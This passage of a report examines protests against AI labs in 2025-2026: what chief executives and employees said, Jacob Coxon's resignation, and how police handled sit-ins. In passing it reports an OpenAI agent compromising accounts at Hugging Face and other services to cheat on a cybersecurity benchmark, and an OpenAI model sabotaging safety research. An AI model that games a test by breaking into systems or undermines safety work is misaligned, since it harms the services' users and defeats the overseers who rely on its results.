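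If this argument is right, Anthropic is protecting Reichstadter more than it is endangering him. But that depends on Anthropic's good influence outweighing the effect of speeding up the race, and Amodei admitted that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The argument also leaves out consent, a large part of Reichstadter's complaint, since a company may honestly believe it is lowering a risk to other people without having asked them.

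Mowshowitz objected that Amodei hardly argued for his claim that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". In the discussion of the delay, one commenter recalled that Amodei had repeatedly put the chance of catastrophe at around 15 to 25%. The two statements are compatible if he expects people to make many wrong choices, but in that case the protesters have good reason to be alarmed.

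Amodei was blunter about stopping. He called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons:

- Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.
- AI will bring great benefits.
- He believes that it is possible to build it safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The worry about authoritarian states is a strong argument against Reichstadter's demand that Anthropic stop immediately, but a weaker one against Trazzi's pledge, which would take effect only if the Chinese companies had stopped too. Anthropic had earlier made a related argument, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing.

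Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, disagreed with Amodei even about whether to pause before China did. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he proposed pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a deal. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

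Amodei's other two reasons would apply even if every company in the world agreed to stop. They suggest he might reject a conditional pause on its merits, which is hard to reconcile with the organisers' account of what he said at Davos. He may have changed his mind between January and November, or the organisers may have left out some of his conditions. His promise to stop if he no longer believed in safe development is also a kind of conditional pause, but it depends on his own beliefs, which outsiders could check far less easily than whether his rivals had stopped.

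### Altman and the people at his offices

Altman has faced more protests than the other two chief executives. In 2023, a handful of people stood outside his talk at University College London to demand that companies like OpenAI stop developing advanced AI. Protests at OpenAI's offices have since ranged from pickets to lobby occupations, but Altman has made no known remark about the peaceful demonstrators there.

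Sam Altman made a public statement after the attack on his home in April 2026. He posted a family photograph in the hope of discouraging the next attacker, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He also used the statement to respond to a critical magazine profile. His comments about an attacker don't show what he thinks of people who hold signs outside his office.

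Altman has moved some way towards the protesters on their main question. By mid-July 2026 he, Amodei and Hassabis had all published detailed views on regulating frontier AI (Axios, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*). On 29 July, less than three weeks after hundreds of marchers had asked him to commit to a conditional pause, he said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI down (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). This falls well short of a pledge, and a summer of unsettling advances in AI had made a slowdown a common topic among people at the leading labs.

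In October Altman was more relaxed about the dangers. In *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that he said AI's benefits justified accepting this harm, and that he and Anthropic still disagreed about regulation. People accept a similar trade with cars and medicines, but it is a much weaker reply to someone who fears extinction, since nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits.

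Trazzi changed his plans in response to Amodei and Altman, who had both urged the government that week to help pace AI development. He announced a march to San Francisco's City Hall, writing that the federal government had not yet responded to the two men, so he would ask the city to step in.

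## What employees said to protesters and about them

The chief executives did not publicly reply to the people outside their offices, but some of their employees stopped to talk, as the protesters had hoped. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter addressed his opening statement to Anthropic's employees as well as its managers and directors. Michaël Trazzi did the same at Google DeepMind. His statement, reproduced in Remmelt's *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (2025), asked staff to "do everything in their power" to stop the race to AGI.

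Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis for a conditional pause, but he left DeepMind's employees to work out for themselves what they could do. The crowd outside OpenAI in March 2026 was more direct, chanting "Quit your job!" and chalking the same words on the street, according to Platformer.

### At the door

Reichstadter told The Verge that Anthropic employees averted their eyes as they passed him, though at least one admitted to sharing some of his fears. He had said he was looking for ten people of integrity at the company. He wanted people to act on their fears, which this employee may not have done. The admission is less surprising at Anthropic than it would be at most companies, because Dario Amodei himself has signed a statement about the risk of extinction.

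Trazzi also reported two conversations with DeepMind employees in London. One told him that AI companies would not release models that could cause a catastrophe, because doing so would hurt the companies themselves. The other thought that AI was more likely than not to cause human extinction, but had chosen to work at DeepMind because it was one of the most safety-conscious companies. Trazzi has claimed wider support among DeepMind's staff, but these conversations are more useful because they include the employees' reasons.

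The two employees seem to have disagreed about how much danger they were in. If companies can be trusted not to release anything catastrophic, extinction should be unlikely unless something other than a release causes it.

During the March protest at OpenAI, Platformer's reporter watched a handful of people walk in and out of the building, "studiously avoiding eye contact". The reporter assumed they were employees. No protester seems to have reported talking with anyone who worked there, either that day or at the other OpenAI protests covered here, although the offices were closed during the February 2025 blockade.

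Elliot Callender spoke with several Anthropic employees during the first days of his hunger strike at the company in November 2026, and they were sympathetic to his appeals, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news story *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026). He also spoke with people he believed were connected with a16z, a venture capital firm whose founders have campaigned against AI regulation, and considered them sympathetic too.

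Callender made several demands, and it matters which ones the employees liked. The Ukrainian story focuses on his demand that Anthropic warn its roughly 250 million users that AI might be an existential threat. An employee could easily support that, since the company had just given its investors a similar warning. It would be much more surprising if employees had agreed with his demand that Anthropic end all its AI research.

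### How far to trust the protesters' accounts

Nearly everything known about these conversations comes from the protesters, who had reason to report supportive remarks and leave out dismissive ones. Even a protester who reported every conversation faithfully could describe only the employees who stopped to talk. Those who walked past may have been hostile, indifferent, busy or in complete agreement, and there is no record of which.

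Politeness makes the reports harder to interpret. Most people are gentle with a stranger who hasn't eaten for days, and he could easily take their concern for his health as support for his cause. If Callender was right about who the a16z people were, their sympathy is a little odd. They may have agreed with him, disliked Anthropic for reasons of their own, or just been nice to him.

Some of the reports are more believable than others. Trazzi had no obvious motive to invent an employee who thought catastrophic releases wouldn't happen, because that employee disagreed with him. The employee who expected extinction was far more useful to his campaign, so a sceptic could reasonably want more evidence that this person existed and expressed the view so strongly. Reichstadter's remark about averted eyes doesn't flatter his protest, and Platformer's reporter, who was not a protester, also saw people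 avert their eyes at OpenAI.

Callender's account has passed through too many hands to bear much weight. InternetUA took its story from another Ukrainian site, itechua, and credited the information to a third outlet, 88Z AI. Comparing it with other coverage turns up three problems:

- **The date.** InternetUA published the story on 28 November and described the fast as being in its third day. By Callender's own count it was in its sixth.
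- **The 40 days.** InternetUA wrote that he did not want to take more radical action lasting over 40 days, so as to spare Anthropic bad publicity. Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, quotes him as saying that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for more than 40 days to put pressure on the company. That sounds more like a threat than a courtesy.
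- **OpenAI.** InternetUA wrote that he would take his demand to OpenAI if Anthropic refused it. TechSpot wrote that he would do so if Anthropic agreed.

Callender probably spoke with some employees, since he was at their front door from Monday to Wednesday of a working week. How far they agreed with him is unknown, because a story that describes a threat as a kindness could also describe a few civil exchanges as sympathy.

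In a post on the fourth day, Thanksgiving, he thanked "everyone who joined me". Davis described him sitting with several people around a table of empty plates. Neither the post nor Davis's article indicates that any of them worked at Anthropic.

Readers can judge the DeepMind employees' arguments without settling any of this. Many people who work on AI might make the same arguments, and their quality doesn't depend on who makes them.

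### Would self-interest prevent a catastrophe?

Trazzi passed on only the gist of what the first employee told him. Written out in full, the argument is something like this:

1. Releasing a model that caused a catastrophe would cost an AI company an enormous amount.
2. Companies avoid doing things that they expect to cost them an enormous amount.
3. Therefore AI companies will not release models that would cause a catastrophe.

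This is a good argument against the fear that a company will knowingly sell something catastrophic, since few executives would want to. But the second premise covers only costs that the company expects, so the conclusion also assumes that the company can tell which models are dangerous before it releases them.

DeepMind's record gives some reason to doubt this. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the UK AI Security Institute had access to it. The release did no known catastrophic harm, but a company that skips an outside check relies on its own staff to find every problem.

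Accidents are a bigger problem for the employee's argument, because they happen without anyone deciding to cause them. In 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, compromised accounts at four online services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The damage was very far from a catastrophe, but it happened without a decision by OpenAI and despite the company's strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

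A catastrophe might not require a release, because a company could still use a model it refuses to sell. The protesters of November 2026 were most afraid of recursive self-improvement, which would take place inside the company. Anthropic already uses its models in this work. It wrote in its share prospectus that "each version of a Claude model assists in building the next", a line quoted in Ban RSI's *Their IPO. Our lives*, the campaign page for the rally on the first day of trading. In June, according to TechSpot, Anthropic had said that Claude could run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, and acknowledged that a model able to build its own successor could make it easier for people to lose control.

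Self-interest also pushes companies to hurry. Anthropic told investors that using Claude to improve itself was "continuously accelerating our pace of development" and strengthening its lead. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and then to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic is legally responsible for the accuracy of the document these passages come from, though Ban RSI chose them to make the company look greedy.

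Suppose that moving faster would make a company worth 10% more but add a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys it. On average, the company would end up with 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.089 times its original value, a gain of almost 9%. Even with a 9% chance of disaster, it would still gain slightly on average. The company can't lose more than its own value, however many other people the disaster kills, so a company deciding on purely commercial grounds would accept far more risk than the public would.

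The best reply on the employee's behalf is that the people who run AI companies care about more than profit. A catastrophe would kill them and their families too. They also have reason to prevent small accidents, which are embarrassing and expensive, and the same precautions may prevent large ones. Airlines are very safe partly because crashes are so bad for business. Anthropic told investors that it was considering changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, to keep people in control of AI development.

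The employee's argument should reassure anyone who imagines an executive approving a model known to be deadly. If AI systems go wrong in small ways first, as OpenAI's agent did, companies will have the motive and the opportunity to learn. But airlines learned from many crashes, under regulators who could ground their planes. The argument gives the protesters little reason to stop worrying about an accident so large that nobody gets to learn from it.

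### Does it help to work at the careful lab?

The second DeepMind employee is helping to build a technology they expect to kill everyone, which can be a reasonable choice. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction from 55% to 54% would save 80 million lives on average. Someone who believed they could contribute even a tiny part of that would have a strong reason to take the job.

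Trazzi's report contains the employee's estimate and the reason for choosing DeepMind. To make a complete argument, it needs two more premises, marked here as additions:

1. AI is more likely than not to cause human extinction.
2. Companies will build frontier AI whether or not this person helps. *(added)*
3. DeepMind is one of the most safety-conscious of those companies.
4. A worried person reduces the danger more by working at a safety-conscious company than by staying away. *(added)*
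5. Therefore a worried person should work at DeepMind.

The employee may have meant something more modest, for example that they wanted to work in AI and DeepMind was the least bad place to do it. That would be an ordinary compromise and not much of an answer to Trazzi.

Whether the fourth premise is true depends heavily on the employee's job. A researcher who finds ways to detect deception in AI models may well make everyone safer, while an engineer who makes the models more capable gives DeepMind's rivals another reason to hurry. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Anthropic, similarly argues that the company's staff should reconsider contributing to capabilities work or demand much stronger governance. Trazzi did not report which kind of work the employee did.

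The third premise can also stop being true after someone has taken the job. An employee might have chosen DeepMind in 2025 because Hassabis took the danger seriously, but a year later Hassabis had handed daily operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu.

#### Whether careful labs speed up the race

Anthropic's staff have their own version of the careful-lab argument. *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* (Raemon, 2026) described a plan that some employees had seemed to imply in conversation. Under this plan, Anthropic would race to build the strongest AI that people could still reliably align, meaning one whose goals they could match to their own, and then use it to improve the world's position. It would not try to control a vast superintelligence.

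Raemon didn't rule out that this could work, but he had decided to join the protest. He objected partly that Anthropic was causing other companies to be reckless. His impression was that OpenAI would be less committed to recursive self-improvement if Anthropic were less committed to it. OpenAI has plenty of its own reasons to automate research, but Amodei has similarly admitted that being ahead accelerates the field, so the effect probably exists, though its size is unknown.

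Raemon's other main objection was about overconfidence. Start-up founders tend to believe in their plans more than the evidence warrants, which is normally fine because those who fail often achieve something useful anyway. But he thought a plan to race right up to the edge of what is safe had no margin for errors that large. This seems right, and it applies to DeepMind too. Being the most careful company in a race is reassuring only if that much care is enough, and an employee who puts the chance of extinction above 50% apparently thinks it isn't.

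Defenders of the careful-lab argument can reply, with good reason, that if the worried employee resigned, DeepMind would hire a replacement who would probably be less worried. The race would continue at almost the same speed, and the company would lose someone who might object when it mattered.

There is some evidence that worried employees object. *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes a New York Times essay by Jasmine Sun, which reported that some "anxious Ants" (Anthropic's employees are known as Ants) had begun asking whether the company should stop training better frontier models even if OpenAI carried on. Such a unilateral stop would go further than the conditional pause that the marchers of March and July wanted, and is closer to what Reichstadter had asked for the year before.

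According to Sun, Amodei rejected the suggestion and told staff that the company could pace itself without harming itself. Less than two weeks after her essay appeared, he announced the delay in training Anthropic's next model, so the anxious employees may have got a small part of what they wanted. He may also have already planned the delay and had it in mind when he answered them.

Raemon thought employees should be doing much more of this. He said they needed a very strong reason to believe that their day job was nearly as valuable as spending all their time and social capital arguing with their leaders, or telling politicians that the law must stop every company from pursuing recursive self-improvement. This is a better challenge to the careful-lab argument than "Quit your job!", because someone can accept that a worried person could be useful inside a lab and still question whether they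 are. An employee who stays to influence the company but never risks an argument has given up most of the reason for staying.

StanislavKrym, replying to Raemon, wondered what could change the minds of Anthropic's staff without empirical evidence that Claude itself was misaligned. He thought that the worrying behaviour an outsider could point to, such as sabotaging safety research, came from an OpenAI model. Anthropic's staff can reasonably conclude from such results that their own methods are working.

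### What current staff have said in public

None of the articles and forum posts covered here quotes a current employee of the three labs by name on the protests, whether supporting the protesters, criticizing their tactics or explaining why they stay in their jobs. Some employees have probably posted about the protests on X or in forum threads, where short replies are easy to miss, but no statement by a named employee became part of the public argument the way the protesters' posts did.

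The closest available evidence comes from unnamed employees. Sun described the employees who questioned Amodei but, in the passage Tadepalli quotes, did not name them. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that people "within our organization" had raised concerns about catastrophic or existential risks, and that these risks would grow as AI systems took over more AI research. This confirms that some employees share the protesters' main fear, but not how many do or what they think of people who fast or block doors because of it.

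Raemon, a protester, tried to describe how the protests' arguments feel to Anthropic's employees. He thought they were very aware of how hard they worked on safety and how much they and the company gave up for it. He imagined that when critics accuse them of thinking the problem is easy, they would reply that they know perfectly well it isn't. He made an effort to be fair to them, but he called this his own model of them, so it should not be quoted as an employee's opinion.

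He also guessed that some employees agree that the labs may eventually have to stop but believe it is "still not quite the time" to insist on it. If he is right, these employees disagree with the protesters mainly about timing, though that would be hard to tell from watching the employees walk past.

Sun reported that Amodei, in rejecting the suggestion that Anthropic should stop training, urged employees to stop listening to outside activists. He may have meant bloggers and campaigners more than the protesters outside the office. Even so, he would have had little reason to say this if no employees were listening, and it is some of the best evidence that activists' arguments had reached them. It fits a 2025 prediction by one of Reichstadter's supporters that protesting at Anthropic would start arguments among its employees. But by the time Amodei said this, the staff had plenty of other things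 to argue about, including a summer of alarming progress in AI and the resignation of their colleague Jacob Coxon.

The protesters kept addressing employees directly. At the rally on 19 November, some signs made sense only to people who followed the field closely. One read "What did METR see?" (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models). Another, aimed at Anthropic, read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". One speaker ended with "shut it down!" and, after the crowd cheered, took the microphone back to explain that this meant shutting down recursive self-improvement.

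Tadepalli, who supported the protest's aim, found all this much too friendly. He thought a reporter would see a family squabble and the public would miss how urgent the problem was. He doubted that harsher signs would alienate sympathetic employees. In 2022 he had helped organise a strike of graduate students at the University of California, many of whom liked their own professors and worried about offending them. The organisers explained that the dispute wasn't personal, and he found that the professors he talked to understood.

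The comparison is encouraging but not very close. The students wanted the university to treat them better, and a professor could sympathise without feeling accused. The protesters at Anthropic were telling employees that their own work might kill everyone. Only some employees would take that well from a stranger, and so far none has said publicly which approach they would prefer protesters to take.

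## Employees who knew the protesters, and employees who left and joined them

Some protesters had worked in the same field as the labs' employees, had read the same forums, and had met some of the employees in person. In November 2026, a man who had worked at Anthropic until September joined the crowd outside its headquarters. These cases can help show whether employees responded differently to people they knew.

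### How protesters and employees know each other

Many lab employees and many protesters belong to the AI safety community, a network of researchers, funders and social circles concerned with catastrophic AI risk. Its members meet through research programmes, conferences, past jobs and shared houses, and argue on forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

Michaël Trazzi worked in AI safety and hosted a podcast, and he still considers himself a researcher. At the March 2026 march, according to Futurism, he told reporters that the warnings came from "me and other researchers" as well as from the labs' chief executives. Before his 2025 fast, he discussed the plan with an acquaintance, who told him that DeepMind should ignore him. He said that during the fast a close colleague of Demis Hassabis passed on his letter. It is unclear whether Trazzi already knew this colleague. Guido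 Reichstadter, by contrast, could give his letter only to a security guard.

Some of the ties are between teachers and students. David Krueger, who spoke at the 19 November rally, is an AI professor at the University of Montreal, according to KQED. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has taught many researchers who now work at the labs, and in October 2026 he used that connection to ask them to leave.

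None of the protest organisers or lab employees quoted here names a friend in the other group. The protester Raemon came closest when he described what Anthropic employees had seemed to imply in conversation, but he didn't identify them.

Friendships can also keep people at a lab. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad, period*, a forum discussion of a post by someone called Holly, one commenter advised people who take a lab job anyway to keep enough of their social life outside the company that fear of losing friends wouldn't stop them from resigning. The commenter suspected that people overestimate how much they influence others and underestimate how much others influence them. If so, an employee who hopes to change a lab from within may change more than the lab does. Another participant thought the original post's advice was overstated and probably harmful.

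### Support inside DeepMind

During his fast, Trazzi wrote that people on the street had supported him, including employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony. When he released his documentary in January 2026, he made the stronger claim that the protest had "received internal support from employees at DeepMind".

Trazzi's announcement of the film did not say how many employees he meant, who they were or what they had done. "Internal support" could mean kind words at the entrance or an argument with managers about the conditional pause. He noted that much more had happened than he had included in the film. No DeepMind employee seems to have publicly confirmed his claim of internal support.

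While the fast was still going on, a commenter in a forum discussion wrote that Trazzi had posted about talking with two sympathetic DeepMind employees and with David Silver, who was "also vaguely sympathetic". Silver led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, so even vague sympathy from him would be interesting. But this is a secondhand summary of Trazzi's impression, and Silver may just have been polite.

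The two employees may be the same two whose arguments Trazzi passed on to reporters. If so, one of them believed that companies would never release a catastrophic model, and could sympathise with a hunger striker while disagreeing with him about the danger.

#### The exchange with Mikhail Samin

Mikhail Samin shared the strikers' fear of AI but thought the hunger strikes were a mistake. He argued that a hunger strike needs a target who must either give in or look like a villain, and he did not expect AI companies to give in to a few outsiders. Trazzi replied that this applied mostly to Reichstadter. He said he had not portrayed Hassabis as a villain and had asked for a statement that was consistent with what Hassabis had already said about safety.

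Samin answered that the pledge would be useful only as a statement of DeepMind's position, because the other companies would not all stop unless the American government made them. He asked why Trazzi didn't want Hassabis to call on the government to stop everyone. By the following autumn, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman were both urging the government to help slow AI down.

One participant thought more highly of the fast after learning about the sympathetic employees at DeepMind, but Samin doubted that those employees had changed their minds. He wrote that some people at DeepMind already put the risk of extinction higher than Eliezer Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky is a writer who thinks that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so Samin was probably exaggerating, since there is little room for a higher estimate. Samin expected such employees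 to sympathise with a hunger striker, and asked whether they "would change anything they're doing".

His objection is strong, because an employee who already expected extinction could agree with everything Trazzi said even if the fast persuaded no one. Samin acknowledged that the fast might prompt such employees to talk to their colleagues about the reasons for it. That would be a real effect, because people who privately agree may not know how many others do.

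Trazzi offered to return to the discussion at the end of the year, and another participant scheduled an email for 20 December to remind them both. Trazzi later called the documentary his best follow-up for Samin. The only thing the announcement adds about what employees did differently is an unexplained claim of internal support.

#### Belief, speech and conduct

"Support" can refer to several kinds of change, and each needs different evidence.

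| Change | What would show it | Reported after the 2025 DeepMind fast |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | An employee says the fast changed their estimate of the risk or their opinion of DeepMind's plans | Nothing |
| Speech inside the company | An employee describes raising the fast or its demand with colleagues or managers | Trazzi's claim of "internal support", without details |
| Conduct | An employee changes projects, refuses work or resigns, and gives the fast as a reason | Nothing |

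Trazzi mostly shows that employees were sympathetic, which needn't involve any of these changes. Other critics of the labs are also bothered that employees don't say publicly what they believe. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński argue that many worried people who join labs to work on safety would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race, and should say so publicly.

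Employees may have ordinary reasons to keep quiet, so their public silence is weak evidence of what they believe. A participant in another forum discussion guessed that large companies let staff talk to journalists only if they trust them not to cause damaging headlines.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs broke some of this silence by signing a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. The letter raised concerns similar to the protesters', but there is no sign that the protests caused it.

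### Why Jacob Coxon left Anthropic

Coxon, 27, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent about three years researching pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that many of the best-known researchers to leave labs with public warnings had worked on safety, whereas Coxon had helped make the models more capable. Asked if he regretted that work, he said "Definitely", but added that the world had looked very different three years earlier.

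He told TIME that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He had concluded that AI development was speeding up and that the changes he was seeing were "not under control". His best example of the speed was mathematics, where AI had recently solved several old problems. He feared that progress in AI research would accelerate in the same way and feed on itself. His example of the lack of control was the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI's models had carried out to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

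Coxon wrote in his resignation thread that many staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", CTech reported. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but had locked themselves into a race because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. He also found it easier to discuss the danger openly at Anthropic than at OpenAI, where he said frequent leaks made people guarded.

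He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), so his resignation doesn't show that the company had broken its own rules. But he expected that the pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners, and he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

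Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares in the company would have vested. That makes it hard to accuse him of exaggerating the danger to make the company's products sound powerful, as critics often say AI companies do. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, so he could conceivably have gained from hurting Anthropic, but he was at least as harsh about OpenAI.

He did not mention the protesters in any of his published reasons. He seems to have formed his view at work and joined them ten weeks later, so his case is poor evidence that pickets persuade employees to resign. At a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement, and the crowd he joined in November was asking for something similar.

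### How his colleagues replied

Before he left, Coxon discussed his decision with "many" colleagues and found broad agreement that the industry's path was dangerous. He said most of them stayed because they had come to accept the race as inevitable and thought the best they could do was to "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible.

Two colleagues soon replied publicly under their own names. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best. But he said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

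Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that many serious researchers put the risk far lower. His figure is not unusual, though. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 10% chance that humanity would lose control of advanced AI, resulting in extinction or something similarly bad. Hubinger's estimate is a guess about an event with no precedent, but it shows outsiders how worried a senior employee is.

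Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, said he was writing in a personal capacity. He agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and said that senior staff tend to worry about this more than junior staff do. In his view, commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors stop companies from giving up the work. He wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI, only methods that could "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

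Both men confirmed Coxon's account of the danger, and neither said that Coxon should have stayed. But Hubinger said that Anthropic was trying its best, while Coxon charged that "neither company is acting responsibly". These claims can both be true only if a company can try its best and still act irresponsibly, which may be what Coxon thinks.

The company's official reply was much more confident. A spokesperson said that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's benefits and risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy and its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. This is compatible with what Hubinger wrote, since the best safeguards in an industry may still be inadequate. But the official statement did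 not mention that the company's alignment lead thought it had no plan for superintelligence.

### Leave, or stay and speak?

A month later, Bengio went further than Coxon in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He recalled that he had once played down the danger himself, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, until ChatGPT came out, when he no longer could.

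His argument to lab employees goes roughly like this:

1. The labs are racing towards recursive self-improvement, and no company or country is ready to build such AI safely.
2. Safety work inside the labs isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of getting the next model out.
3. Governments are unlikely to regulate the labs in time.
4. Safety researchers could do more good elsewhere, for example at LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build AI that stays under human control.

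Bengio conceded that there are "real reasons" to stay, above all that lab employees have far more information and resources than the public. Someone who studies how the newest models deceive people needs access to those models, so LawZero would have to offer something good enough to make up for losing that access.

He was also recruiting. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, and he wrote that it lacked time and "people like you". He therefore had an interest in the answer, but his advice was also more practical than a chant of "Quit your job!" because it included a place to go.

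Employees who stayed have a better argument than fatalism. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that researchers will need more powerful AI to make later AI safe, according to Nolan. If he is right, much of the most important safety research can happen only where such models exist. Pachocki also called the race towards recursive self-improvement risky and favoured voluntary steps and binding rules to slow it, so his argument supports working at a lab more than it supports the labs' current pace.

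Another reason to stay is that insiders can speak with authority. A participant in *Debate: Is it ethical to work at AI capabilities companies?* thought it would be reasonable to work for a company whose leader regularly told large audiences that its technology would kill everyone and begged them to stop it. Hubinger's reply to Coxon partly meets this standard, since he is senior and told the public how likely he thought extinction was, but he did not ask anyone to stop Anthropic.

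The same participant also raised the argument that it may make sense to hold on to power even without being able to speak openly or see how to do good. This argument is much weaker, because it could excuse almost anyone for staying in almost any job.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post for people considering lab jobs, expresses doubt that one more researcher would improve the odds much. It also warns that a contract might stop employees from sharing an important safety discovery outside the company. The post claims that no lab has a workable approach to aligning AI smarter than people, which is close to what Hubinger said about his own employer. The two sides agree on the problem but disagree about whether an outsider or an employee has the better chance of fixing it.

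Coxon asked employees to choose between putting their heads down and taking the moment "to call for different conditions". They could do the latter without resigning, as some Anthropic employees did that autumn when they asked whether the company should stop training better models.

### Did personal ties make the responses warmer?

Coxon returned to Anthropic as a protester on 19 November. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reported that AI researchers were among the crowd. But Coxon seems to be the only former employee of the three labs whom reporters identified at any of these protests. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) observed that others had left AI companies with similar warnings before him.

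Employees gave more attention and support to people closer to them. They mostly avoided eye contact with Reichstadter, who was a stranger to most of Anthropic's staff. Employees talked with Trazzi, who knew the field, and may have given him some help with his letter. Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon in detail.

But Coxon differed from the hunger strikers in other ways. He had just given up a job and shares, and he wasn't fasting or asking for a meeting. His post reached more than 90 million views within a day, at the end of a summer in which AI systems had attacked real companies. It also made claims about what his colleagues believed, and those colleagues were unusually well placed to confirm them. Hubinger and Marks might have responded the same way to a former colleague they barely knew.

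If personal loyalty prompted the replies from Coxon's former colleagues in September, some of them might have spoken up for him when he joined the protest in November. None seems to have done so publicly, but this is only a rough test, because the share sale gave everyone at Anthropic a reason to be careful that day.

The ties therefore seem to have made employees' existing worries more visible without making them much friendlier to protest. Hubinger presumably held a view close to his 10% estimate before Coxon resigned, and Samin said the gloomiest people at DeepMind already held their views too. Some employees may have been warmer in private, but there is little evidence of this beyond the protesters' own reports.

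## Security guards, police and office lockdowns

Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's headquarters at 500 Howard Street for 30 days in 2025, and nobody seems to have made him leave. In November 2026 he joined a sit-in at the same building, and police arrested him that afternoon for blocking the front doors. He was protesting against the same company for much the same reason, so the blocked doors almost certainly explain the different response.

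Elsewhere too, guards and police have mostly tolerated protesters on the pavement, told those in a lobby or doorway to leave, and arrested those who refused. Threats of violence have led to much stronger measures, including a lockdown at OpenAI in November 2025 over fears about one of Stop AI's founders.

### On the pavement

When protesters gathered outside OpenAI in March 2026 to oppose its Pentagon contract, security guards enforced "strict boundaries" around the company's property, Local News Matters reported. The demonstrators still covered the pavement in chalk slogans.

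Police had set the same boundary when Stop AI chained OpenAI's front door in February 2025. Officers told the protesters they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*.

It is hard to tell how tolerant Anthropic was of Reichstadter's fast. If he kept to the public pavement, the company may have had no easy way to remove him. Pictures of guards dragging away a man who hadn't eaten for weeks would also have harmed it more than letting him sit there in his folding chair. He ended the fast because his body "was beginning to shut down", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

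Elliot Callender began his own fast at the building four days after the sit-in of November 2026. A photograph published by Pho shows him on the eighth day, holding a sign in front of an entrance. The arrests apparently did not make Anthropic or its guards less willing to tolerate a hunger striker.

PauseAI US's protests are calm partly because the group tries to give guards little reason to intervene. In a public statement after the 2025 lockdown, it said that it consults the authorities and any on-site security about its protests. It rejects signs that someone could read as suggesting violence, such as those showing blood, and assigns one volunteer to keep the pavement clear.

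### In lobbies and doorways

When climate and community groups entered Anthropic's New York lobby on 9 November 2026, police arrived after about 15 minutes, Pak reported. He counted perhaps two dozen officers, about twice the number of protesters inside. The lobby is private property, so police could arrest anyone who refused to leave. They gave that warning through a megaphone and then ushered people out. Five protesters sat down and waited for the police to arrest them.

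Pak also saw a few people push past the protesters angrily, while others by the lifts smiled and took pictures. He guessed that the angry ones were probably Anthropic employees.

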